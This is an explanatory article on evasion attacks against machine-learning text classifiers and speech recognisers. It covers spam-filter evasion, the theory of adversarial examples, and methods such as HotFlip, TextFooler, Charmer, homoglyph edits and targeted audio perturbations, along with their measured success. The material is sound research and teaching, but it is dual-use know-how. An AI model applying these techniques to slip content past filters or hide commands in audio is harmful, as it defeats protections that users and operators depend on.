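# Evasion attacks on text classifiers and speech recognition

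## What an evasion attack is and how text and speech reach a model

An evasion attack changes an input to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong output. For example, a spammer might pad an advertisement with innocent words until the filter lets it through, or someone might add faint noise to a recording so that speech recognition software transcribes a sentence nobody spoke. The change, such as a swapped letter or an added sound, is called a perturbation. In most cases the attacker also needs people to notice little or nothing, because the advertisement still has to sell something and a hiss in the recording could make listeners suspicious.

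Evasion and poisoning, the two main ways to make a model err, happen at different times. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), places poisoning in the training stage, when an attacker plants or relabels training examples, or tampers with the model's parameters or code, so that the model learns the wrong thing. In evasion, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and alters only its input. A poisoner therefore needs some access to the training process, while an evader often needs only to send the system input, as any user can. Backdoor attacks involve both stages, since the attacker plants a pattern during training and then puts the same pattern into later inputs. NIST's taxonomy covers the manipulation of chatbots through their prompts under separate headings.

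### From spam filters to images, text and speech

By the early 2000s, before anyone had a theory of evasion attacks, spammers had learned to insert harmless words into their messages and to break up incriminating ones with stray punctuation. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modeled this as a mathematical game between a spammer and a naive Bayes filter. The filter gives each word a weight according to how much more common the word is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Each alteration to the message carries a penalty for the spammer, who looks for the set of alterations that brings the total under the threshold with the smallest combined penalty. If even that penalty exceeds the value of a delivered message, the spammer leaves the message alone. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that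 the spammer knew everything about the filter, which they admitted was unlikely in practice.

In 2005, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* dropped that assumption and worked out how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to defeat it. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, which they published the same year, tested the idea on two filters built from half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers were already using them. Words much more common in ordinary English than in spam worked better. Lowd and Meek calculated from the filters' weights that an attacker with a well-chosen list but no feedback from the filter needed 150 words or fewer to get half of the blocked spam through. An attacker who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed only 30.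 Both filters were strict enough to block one legitimate message in ten.

Evasion attacks became famous through image recognition. In 2013 two groups independently used a model's own mathematics to search for input changes that would cause errors. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from 2013 but was posted later, did this for several widely used classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did it for deep neural networks and gave the altered inputs their current name, "adversarial examples". They made barely visible changes to photographs, and the network labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. On images of handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while calculated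 perturbations about one-sixteenth as large left none.

The networks withstood a lot of random damage but failed under a small amount of chosen damage, which the theory of small changes explains. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) complain that many later researchers dated the whole field from 2014, when the image results began to attract attention, and so rediscovered things the spam researchers already knew.

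Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, then applied the method to text again, this time against a neural network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. By replacing about 9 words in an average review of 71, they made it misclassify all of some 2,000 reviews that it had previously classified correctly. The result is weaker than it sounds because the network had trained on those reviews. On unseen reviews, its accuracy was 78% without an attack.

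Attacks on speech recognition followed. Early attacks on existing recordings could only cause errors or steer the transcript towards a similar-sounding phrase. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) altered recordings so that the speech recognition system DeepSpeech transcribed them as any phrase the researchers chose. According to NIST's taxonomy, more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning appeared between 2021 and July 2024. Theorists also still study the original image problem, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

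### How a message becomes a probability

A computer stores text as code points, the numbers that Unicode, the standard for digital text, assigns to characters. The message "I hate this so much!" is stored as 20 code points: 73 for the capital I, 32 for the space, then 104, 97, 116 and 101 for the letters of "hate", and so on to 33 for the exclamation mark. A font turns these numbers into the shapes a reader sees, but a text classifier receives only the numbers.

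*Behind the pipeline*, a lesson from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, traces this same message through a small classifier of positive and negative sentiment. First, a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the numbered pieces a language model reads, turns the message into eight numbers: 1045 for "I", 5223 for "hate", four more for the remaining words and the exclamation mark, and two that mark the beginning and the end. Each number is a position in a fixed list, so the piece at 5224 need not have anything to do with hating.

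The model swaps each number for a vector, a list of several hundred values (768 is common in smaller models) that it learned in training. Its layers then repeatedly mix the vectors, so that what the model computes for "hate" comes to depend on the words around it. At the end stand two raw scores, 4.17 for "negative" and −3.35 for "positive". To get probabilities, the software raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum:

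$$P(\text{negative}) = \frac{e^{4.17}}{e^{4.17} + e^{-3.35}} \approx \frac{64.7}{64.7 + 0.035} \approx 0.9995$$

If the software picks the likelier of two classes, an attacker only has to push a probability of 0.9995 below 0.5, which means closing the gap of about 7.5 between the two classes' scores.

The attacker can work at either end of this chain. Replacing a word with another of similar meaning gives the model a different vector. Changing a single character can have a disproportionate effect because the tokenizer matches code points, not appearances. Cyrillic а has the code point 1072 and Latin a has 97, so unless an earlier step converts one into the other, a word with the wrong а no longer matches its usual entry. The tokenizer then splits the word into different pieces or marks it as unknown. The network that Papernot and colleagues attacked had a dictionary of 10,000 words and one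 shared entry for everything else, so any misspelling outside that dictionary reached the model as the same entry.

### How a second of sound becomes a transcript

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) begins its history of speech recognition with Radio Rex, a celluloid toy dog from the 1920s. Sound energy at around 500 hertz released a spring that moved the dog. The mechanism responded only to energy at that pitch, not to the dog's name itself, so other sounds with enough energy there would presumably have moved the dog too. Modern systems also work from measurements of the sound, though they measure far more than one pitch.

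In DeepSpeech, the system Carlini and Wagner attacked, one second of sound starts as 16,000 samples. Each is a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767 that records the air pressure at one instant. The software divides the second into 50 frames, one for every 320 samples, and calculates how much energy each frame holds at different frequencies. Roughly like human hearing, it distinguishes low pitches more finely than high ones and compresses the loudness scale. The neural network then receives a sequence of 50 short lists of frequency features.

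For every frame, the network gives a probability to each letter from a to z, to the space, and to a blank that means "no new letter here". A decoder turns these 50 sets of probabilities into a phrase. It merges repeated letters and then removes the blanks, so "h h e l blank l o" becomes "hello" because the blank separates the two l's. A quick decoder takes the most likely symbol in each frame. A more careful one keeps several candidate phrases and picks the best at the end, and an attack tuned to the quick decoder may not work against it. Many newer systems replace the letter-by-letter stage with a network that generates the text piece by piece, but they commonly start from similar frequency features.

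### Steps and slopes

Text changes in discrete steps and sound changes almost continuously, which explains much of the difference between the two kinds of attack. No character lies halfway between "a" and "b", and no word halfway between "good" and "bad". An attacker can calculate which direction to move a word's vector, but the resulting vector usually doesn't correspond to any word. Papernot and colleagues had to search their dictionary for the word whose vector best fitted the direction they wanted. Their search didn't require the replacement to make sense in the sentence, so a reader may well find the result odd. In audio, an attacker has 16,000 values a second to work with and can raise or lower each one slightly. Carlini and Wagner could trace the effect of these small changes through the whole calculation, from the samples to the network's output, and adjust them all together.

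Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, also notes that perturbations of text had been conspicuous, while those of images and sound were subtle. Boucher made text perturbations less noticeable by altering a text's encoding without changing how it is displayed. This works because the model doesn't receive what a person perceives, which is also true of speech. A text classifier receives numbered pieces instead of the shapes a reader sees, and a speech recogniser receives frequency features instead of the voice a listener hears. An attacker looks for changes that greatly alter the model's input but that a person barely perceives.

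### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and can calculate how each part of the input affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. NIST calls the cases in between gray-box, such as when the attacker knows the model's design but not its weights. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' work was a white-box attacker, and the one who sent test messages to Lowd and Meek's filters was a black-box attacker.

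Researchers run white-box attacks to learn how badly a model can fail against the best-informed attacker. These attacks require the model's weights. Few companies release the weights of their spam filters, but many classifiers are free to download, including the sentiment model in Hugging Face's lesson.

Black-box attackers differ in how much of the model's output they can see. An attacker who sees probabilities can tell that an edit helped if, for example, the probability drops from 0.9995 to 0.97. One who sees only the final label learns nothing until it changes, and so tends to need more attempts. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

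An attacker can also avoid most queries by building the attack on a different model and hoping that it carries over, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues tested this with six digit classifiers. Images that fooled one classifier also fooled another between 2% and 87% of the time, depending on the pair, so an attacker can't assume that transfer will work on a particular target. Biggio and Roli add that even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. Someone attacking a spam filter knows that it classifies emails and can guess what sort of emails its makers trained it on.

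A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong output, and an untargeted attack aims at any wrong output. (Biggio and Roli use "targeted" differently, for attacks on particular inputs or users.) With only two classes the two goals are the same, because a spam message that is not labeled "spam" can only be labeled "legitimate". The distinction matters a great deal in speech recognition. Carlini and Wagner point out that making a system write "test sentense" for "test sentence" counts as an untargeted success but is of little use to anyone. A targeted attack that makes the system write a command the speaker never gave would be more useful to an attacker.

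### Measuring success

Any claim that an attack succeeded has to state the size of the perturbation, since anyone can defeat a classifier by replacing the whole message. For text, researchers usually count the changed characters or words. For sound, they often use the signal-to-noise ratio, which measures in decibels how much stronger the original is than the perturbation. The original has ten times the perturbation's amplitude at 20 decibels and a hundred times at 40. Carlini and Wagner instead compare the loudest points of the two sounds and write the result with a minus sign, so −40 decibels means a quieter perturbation than −20.

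The attack success rate is the share of inputs the model originally handled correctly that the attack turns into the intended error. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 messages correctly, and an untargeted attack makes it mislabel 720 of those 900. The attack success rate is 720 ÷ 900, or 80%, and accuracy falls from 90% to 18%. Counting every wrong answer, including the 100 mistakes the classifier made without the attack, would give 82% instead. Rates from different papers are therefore comparable only when they use the same denominator.

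Speech needs a finer measure, because a transcript can be partly right. The word error rate adds up the wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript and divides by the number of words actually spoken. If a person says "turn off the kitchen light" and the software writes "turn of the chicken light now", two words are wrong, none is missing and one is extra:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{2 + 0 + 1}{5} = 60\%$$

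Extra words can push the word error rate above 100%. The rate also ignores meaning, so transcribing "Turn off the kitchen light" as "Turn on the kitchen light" scores only 20%, although it reverses the request. Carlini and Wagner therefore counted a targeted attack as a success only when the transcript matched the chosen phrase exactly.

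## What theory says about why small changes work

Nearly every evasion attack solves a version of the same optimization problem. Call the original input *x*, the perturbation *δ*, the model *C* and the output the attacker wants *t*. The attacker then looks for the smallest change that produces the chosen output:

$$\text{minimize size}(\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) = t$$

For an untargeted attack, the condition becomes *C*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *C*(*x*). Many attackers instead fix a limit on the size of the change and push the model's output as far towards *t* as that limit allows.

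Carlini and Wagner measured the perturbation's size in decibels relative to the recording. If the perturbation peaks at 100 and the recording at 10,000, the size is 20 × log₁₀(100/10,000), or −40 decibels. The condition that the transcript match the chosen phrase was harder to handle, because a transcript either matches or doesn't, which leaves an attacker no gradient to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced the condition with a loss, a number that falls as the chosen phrase becomes more probable. They minimized a weighted sum of the loss and the perturbation's energy while keeping the perturbation under a loudness limit. Each time they found a solution, they lowered the limit and searched again, until they found no more solutions.

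In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018), Lei, Wu and colleagues allowed at most *m* replacements in a text and looked for the set that made the wrong label most probable. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), on attacks against fact-checking systems, sets a similar limit on homoglyphs and invisible characters. Counting edits is a crude measure, since replacing "good" with "decent" or with "bad" counts as one edit either way. Lei and colleagues therefore also required replacements to be close in meaning and to leave the sentence reading naturally.

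### Many small pushes

When researchers first found that tiny changes could fool neural networks, some blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the opposite. Suppose a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every input by a small step *ε*, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, makes every one of these changes push the score the same way. With *n* inputs and a mean absolute weight of *m*, the score moves by

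$$\varepsilon \times m \times n$$

A hypothetical linear model scores one second of sound from 16,000 samples, each scaled to lie between −1 and 1. If the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and an attacker shifts every sample by 0.001 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 0.001 × 0.01 × 16,000 = 0.16. With only 100 inputs and the same mean weight, it would rise by 0.001. If the score started 0.1 below the threshold, the first attack would succeed and the second would cover only 1% of the gap, even though each input changed by the same amount in both.

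Random noise changes the score much less because its effects mostly cancel out. If all 16,000 weights had size 0.01, random steps of plus or minus 0.001 would typically move the score by about 0.0013, less than a hundredth of the change from the calculated steps. That fits the early results on handwritten digits, where heavy random noise did less damage than much smaller calculated changes.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers of neural networks choose nearly linear components because these are easier to train, even though the networks are not linear overall. If that is right, one well-aimed step should often be enough to fool a network. Their fast gradient sign method calculates once how the model's error responds to each input value, then moves every value by *ε* in the direction that increases the error. On a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the method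 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network that read all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong. Each step was a quarter of the range from black to white, so the changes were visible, but people could still read the digits.

Carlini and Wagner found that the single step could make a speech transcript wrong but wasn't effective at producing a phrase of their choice. The loss at first fell faster in the step's direction than along the path to a successful attack, but it soon levelled off. They attributed this to the conversion of sound into frequency features and the network's many rounds of calculation, and concluded that linearity "does not hold on the audio domain". That seems too sweeping, since the single step could still make transcripts wrong. The linear argument seems to explain how small changes to a recording disrupt a transcript, but not how an attacker produces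 a whole chosen sentence.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) object that attacks on images with many small, recalculated steps beat single-step attacks, which suggests that curvature matters even close to the original input. Tanay and Griffin (2016) offer an alternative explanation in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They propose that the boundary between two classes tilts so that it passes very close to the data in directions along which the data hardly vary. A small move in such a direction crosses the boundary.

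### A few large jumps

An attacker can't move every word of a message by a thousandth. Text attacks rely on a few large changes instead, as an invented spam filter shows. Three words in a message have weights of 1.8, 1.5 and 1.1, and the filter adds a constant, or bias, of −3.0. The total is 1.4, which gives a spam probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4}} \approx 0.80$$

The spammer now replaces one letter of the second word with a look-alike, which turns the word into an unknown token with a weight of 0. The total falls to −0.1 and the probability to about 0.48, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 lets the message through. Although the invented filter is linear, the attack works by removing one word's entire weight, not by adding up many tiny effects.

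The hard part is choosing the edits. Suppose a message has 100 characters, each with 40 possible substitutes, and the attacker may change three. There are 161,700 ways to choose the three positions and 64,000 ways to fill them:

$$\binom{100}{3} \times 40^3 = 161{,}700 \times 64{,}000 \approx 10 \text{ billion}$$

Trying every combination of three edits would take about four months at a thousand attempts a second. A fourth edit would raise the number of combinations to about 10 trillion. Lei and colleagues proved that finding the best set of edits is NP-hard in general, so there is almost certainly no fast method that always finds it.

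Most attackers settle for a greedy search. They try each possible edit, keep the best one, and then repeat the search with that edit in place. In the example, choosing three edits this way takes 4,000 + 3,960 + 3,920 = 11,880 attempts. An attacker who knows the weights can avoid most of these by estimating each edit's effect from the gradient, as the character-swapping attack HotFlip does.

Greedy search works perfectly on the three-word filter because each word contributes separately, but it can fail when edits depend on each other. For example, a filter might block any message containing "prize" or "winner". If a message contains both words, disguising only one leaves it blocked, so a greedy search has no basis for starting with either, even though disguising both would get the message through.

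The guarantee therefore needs a condition that excludes such cases. A function *f* that gives the best score reachable by editing a set of positions is submodular if extra edits bring diminishing returns. Formally, for any set *A* contained in a larger set *B*, and any position *i* outside *B*,

$$f(A \cup \{i\}) - f(A) \;\geq\; f(B \cup \{i\}) - f(B)$$

If *f* is submodular and never falls as the attacker edits more positions, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the largest possible increase in the score. The filter that blocks "prize" or "winner" violates submodularity because the second edit raises the score more than the first.

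Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two kinds of text classifier, under narrow conditions. One is a simplified convolutional network, which scores short windows of words. The windows must not overlap, the final weights can't be negative, and the attacker may use only replacements that don't lower any of the network's intermediate scores. The other is a recurrent network that reads word by word and whose memory holds only one number. The recurrent network they attacked in their experiments had 512 hidden units, so the proof doesn't cover it. Even where the guarantee holds, 63% of the possible increase may be too little to change the label. A failed search also doesn't show that a message is safe. Showing that requires a certified bound, which is a proof that covers every permitted edit.

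Greedy search nevertheless did well in practice. On a convolutional network that classified Yelp reviews, with up to 20% of words replaceable, greedy search on the model's score succeeded 45.0% of the time, compared with 9.1% for a method that treated the network as locally linear. Lei and colleagues' method, which used gradients to pick promising words and then tested actual replacements, reached 55.9%. They attributed the linear method's low success rate partly to synonyms' vectors being too far apart for a local estimate to hold. For word swaps, then, the linear argument helps identify which words to replace but predicts the effect of a replacement poorly.

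### Patterns that people do not use

A third explanation is that models learn to rely on patterns that small changes can disrupt. Training rewards a classifier for using anything that predicts the right label, whether or not a person would notice it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) calls a feature, meaning a measurable pattern in the input, useful if it correlates with the correct label on average. If the label *y* is +1 or −1 and *f*(*x*) is the strength of the feature, the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) must be positive. The feature is robust if this average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. A useful but non-robust feature helps with ordinary inputs, but an attacker can reverse it with a small change.

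To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered photographs so that a trained network assigned each one to a different, randomly chosen class, then labelled each photograph with that class. A photograph that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these seemingly mislabelled photographs and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the new network classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

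A stricter version of the experiment gave all the pictures in a class the same wrong label. A network that relied on the pictures' visible content would therefore learn to give wrong answers, yet the new network still classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. It must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds in ordinary photographs, which is hard to explain if perturbations only exploit random flaws in one network.

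This account predicts that attacks will transfer between models trained on similar data, because those models will learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues found that the network designs that learned best from the mislabelled pictures were also the ones the original attacks fooled most often. But they acknowledged that fragile features are not the only cause of adversarial examples, since Preetum Nakkiran had built some that don't use them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions whether the features are truly useful. Ilyas and colleagues had extracted them with networks trained on labelled images, and what helps those networks may not help models that learn in other ways.

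The idea also applies to text. Suppose that in some collection of reviews, "flick" happens to appear mostly in bad reviews and "film" in good ones. A classifier can use that difference, and swapping one word for the other would then reverse the signal, even though a reader takes them to mean the same thing. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019), a survey of text attacks, lists non-robust features and linearity as the two main explanations, both of which come from image research.

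Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, trained text classifiers to discard non-robust features. On three standard datasets, their models withstood attacks much better and lost almost no accuracy on ordinary text. This supports the account, but the discarded features were probably mostly redundant in these datasets, since accuracy should have dropped if they had carried much information of their own.

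In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) tested a similar hypothesis for speech, that recognisers depend on parts of the signal that people don't need. They split recordings into components, removed faint ones and checked whether the transcript changed. Error rates were as high as 100%, but listeners noticed no statistically significant difference. Researchers can also do the reverse. The hidden voice commands used in *Can you hear me now?* (2020) come from a program that removes what the recogniser doesn't use, including much of what people rely on. Together, the two methods are good evidence that listeners and machines use different parts of the sound. They are weaker evidence for useful features in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, since a recogniser might also fail on stripped-down speech because its training data included none.

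Transfer between models gives mixed support to the theory that shared data produce shared weaknesses. Earlier studies of large speech models found almost no targeted transfer, even between models trained in exactly the same way. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) found substantial targeted transfer among newer models that first learn from unlabelled recordings. Six models that had learned from recordings similar to those used for the attack reproduced the attacker's text with word-level success rates of 50% to 81%. The rates stayed below 8% for models without this first stage. Olivier and colleagues think that targeted attacks need a large overlap in features to transfer, and that learning from unlabelled sound encourages such overlap. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), altered speech made to fool the recogniser Whisper also caused errors in two other families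 of models, which suggests that different designs share weaknesses.

### Newer theories from image research

One recent explanation is that networks appear to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, a condition known as superposition. The concepts then can't all have independent directions, so a change along one concept's direction also affects others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that this may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and training for robustness changed superposition. The paper showed only the second effect in a full-sized image network, so whether superposition causes the weakness there remains open. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues,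 2025) makes the more modest claim that superposition can cause vulnerability and complements the older explanations.

Salvatore and colleagues measured how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to one class. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network gave a class, such as "cat", a probability of at least 90%. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural pictures of one class varied in roughly 10 to 20. If the "cat" region fills nearly the whole space, every picture of a dog lies close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions resisted attacks better, though even the most robust had regions far larger than those of natural pictures.

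The experiments in that paper are all on images. The argument might extend to sound, which also has thousands of finely adjustable values, but its implications for text, which changes in discrete steps, are less clear. Salvatore et al. and Gorton and Lewis both write that researchers do not agree on why adversarial examples exist.

### The gap between encoding and display

Invisible edits to text work because different sequences of code points can look identical on a screen. *When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) calls this mismatch the visualization gap. Zero-width characters or well-chosen homoglyphs can therefore change the model's input substantially without changing what the reader sees. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) reports that a single edit of this kind could significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance. Swapping in characters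 that look similar but not identical exploits a related weakness, since most neural language systems have no built-in representation of visual similarity between characters (*Text Processing Like Humans Do*, 2019).

The gap between how text is encoded and how it is displayed is not the whole explanation, because attacks can also fool models that read the displayed text. *When Vision Fails* tested such models with small accent marks, which are visible but leave the words readable. One system turned each message into an image, read the text back from it, and passed the result to a classifier of toxic comments. Its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 31.8% when the attacker could add up to five marks. Displaying the text first removes the difference between encodings that look identical, but it adds an image-reading model with its own weaknesses.

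The gap doesn't account for synonym swaps either, since the reader and the model both receive the new word. It also doesn't apply directly to sound, because changing the samples in a recording changes the sound wave that leaves the loudspeaker, even when nobody can hear the difference.

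## Laboratory experiments with misspellings and synonym swaps

Between 2017 and 2019, several research groups built programs that misspell words or replace them with synonyms until a classifier makes a mistake. Researchers still use these programs as standard tests. *ZeroGAR* (2026), for example, runs two of them, HotFlip and TextFooler, against models that classify linked items from their text.

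### Estimating a swap from the gradient

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a white-box classifier that read news items one character at a time and sorted them by topic. The classifier received each character as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position identified the character. Replacing "d" with "P" therefore changes the entry for "d" from 1 to 0 and the entry for "P" from 0 to 1.

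HotFlip looks for the swap that most increases the loss *J*, which here rises as the correct topic becomes less probable. The gradient gives the slope of *J* for every entry in every list, including the entries that are currently 0. Replacing character *a* with character *b* at position *i* should then change the loss by about

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

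If the slope is 1.4 for "P" and −0.3 for "d", the estimated increase is 1.4 − (−0.3) = 1.7. One run of the model and one backward calculation give all the slopes. Testing every swap in a 200-character news item, with an alphabet of 70 characters, would instead take 200 × 69 = 13,800 runs.

The estimate is rough because it assumes that the gradient stays the same while an entry jumps from 0 to 1. HotFlip therefore recalculates the gradient after each swap. It also uses beam search, keeping the ten most promising versions of the text at every stage, so that one poor choice doesn't ruin the attack.

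Ebrahimi and colleagues used AG's News, a collection of about 128,000 news items in four topics. One item described the mood in the South African township of Soweto on its 100th birthday. Changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's prediction from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. When HotFlip could change up to a tenth of the characters, it caused the classifier to choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the items tested.

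The classifier computed its representation of each word from the word's letters, so one wrong letter could change that representation greatly. When "local" was misspelled as "loral", the nearest words in the model's vocabulary included "moral" and "coral", but "local" was not among the closest five.

HotFlip did much worse when it replaced whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier of short film reviews, accepting a replacement only if it was the same part of speech as the original word and the two words' vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.8. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1.) With one or two swaps per review, they fooled the classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly.

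### Searching without the weights

An attacker who can't see a model's weights can still find the important words in a text by deleting each one in turn and checking how the model's output probabilities change. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, which ranks words in a similar way and misspells the top-ranked ones. Later that year, *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) combined misspellings with word replacements. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which uses only synonyms.

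One of TextFooler's published examples starts with this sentence from a film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." A neural network that processed text word by word correctly labelled the sentence negative.

TextFooler first deletes each of the 12 words in turn and asks the classifier for its probabilities. If *F* is the probability of the correct label and *X* the whole sentence, the importance of a word *w* is

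$$I(w) = F(X) - F(X \text{ without } w)$$

Suppose the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.90, and 0.65 after "contrived" is deleted. The word then scores 0.25. If deleting a word changes the label, TextFooler also adds the increase in the new label's probability, which raises the word's rank. It then removes function words such as "the" and "are" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to make the sentence ungrammatical.

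For the highest-ranked word, TextFooler collects up to 50 words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's, and discards those that are a different part of speech. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses a separate language model to compare the result with the earlier version. It then discards candidates that change the sentence too much and tests the rest on the classifier.

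If any candidate flips the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability most and moves on to the next word. In the example, it replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the network classified the review as positive. Because the search stops at the first flip, the first two of these three word replacements can't have been enough.

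The altered sentence is still plainly a complaint, but "engineered" is less scornful than "contrived". The attack therefore removed some real evidence for the negative label as well as exploiting a quirk of the network.

TextBugger follows much the same steps but tries more kinds of edit. In a long text, it first finds the sentences that contribute most to the label, then ranks the words inside them. For each word, it tries inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a character with one that looks similar or is adjacent on the keyboard, and substituting a related word. It keeps the edit that most lowers the correct label's probability. The attack fails if the text's similarity to the original falls below 0.8.

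DeepWordBug is cruder. In one version, it scores each word by how much the classifier's output changes when the word is replaced with the entry for unknown words. It then makes a random misspelling in each of the highest-scoring words, such as changing "heart" to "herat", until it reaches a fixed number of edits. It doesn't compare alternative misspellings or stop when the label flips.

Later attacks differ from earlier ones mostly in how they score words. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) describes attacks that rank words with SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the parts of the input.

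### How far accuracy fell

Gao and colleagues tested DeepWordBug on eight datasets, including emails from the energy company Enron mixed with spam. A network that read whole words classified 96.4% of these emails correctly before the attack and 25.8% after it. The attack could change up to 30 characters in emails that averaged 190 words. The same number of edits to randomly chosen words lowered accuracy to 67.8%, a larger drop than on the other seven datasets, where random edits lowered the same kind of network's accuracy by less than eight percentage points. On the emails, the accuracy of a network that read single characters, and so had no unknown words, never fell below 75%.

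Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to attack BERT, a language model released by Google in 2018 and then among the best available for classification. BERT's accuracy on single sentences from film reviews fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. Most of this drop came from choosing which words to replace, since replacing the same share of randomly chosen words lowered accuracy only to 68.3%. BERT was still harder to fool than older designs. On full-length film reviews, its accuracy fell to 13.6%, while a convolutional network's fell from 89.2% to zero after TextFooler changed only 3.5% of the words.

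In the same experiments, the accuracy of a fake-news detector fell to 19.3% under attack. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make real articles look fake, but much harder to make fake ones look real. Since someone spreading false stories needs fake articles to pass as real, the overall accuracy figure overstates the practical danger.

By 2024 many researchers considered misspellings a weak attack because spelling correction seemed to stop them. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, challenged this with an attack called Charmer, which ranks positions in the text instead of words. Charmer puts a space at each position, including the gaps between characters, and measures how much the loss rises. It then tries deletion and every character in the alphabet at the 20 positions where the loss rose most. It makes the most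 damaging edit and ranks all the positions again before choosing the next.

On SST-2, a set of short film-review extracts, Charmer fooled BERT on every extract that BERT had classified correctly. It needed an average of 1.47 character edits in extracts of roughly 106 characters. But each edit took roughly 1,330 queries, about 214 to test the positions in an average extract and 1,120 to try 55 characters and a deletion at 20 positions. That makes about 2,000 queries per extract.

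| Attack | Classifier and texts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average change | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | BERT, film-review sentences | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% of words | 166 |
| TextFooler | BERT, full film reviews | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% of words | 1,134 |
| TextFooler | BERT, news topics | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% of words | 357 |
| TextBugger | fastText, full film reviews | 86.7% | about 13% | 5.0% of words | no count (0.03 seconds) |
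| TextBugger | fastText, toxic comments | 84.3% | about 35% | 5.7% of words | no count (0.03 seconds) |
| Charmer | BERT, film-review extracts | 92.4% | 0% | 1.5 characters | about 2,000 |

FastText is a small classifier from Facebook that anyone can download. Li and colleagues report attack success rates of 85.4% and 58.2% against it. The table's accuracies after the attack are calculated from those rates, assuming that they cover only texts that fastText classified correctly before the attack. Charmer's query count is the estimate given above.

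Abad Rocamora and colleagues also ran the older attacks against the same BERT model. TextFooler succeeded on 95.2% of the extracts, DeepWordBug on 81.4% and TextBugger on 68.5%. TextFooler changed 17 characters on average, more than ten times as many as Charmer. However, counting characters favours misspellings over synonym swaps, because replacing one long word can take eight or ten edits and still leave a sentence that reads smoothly.

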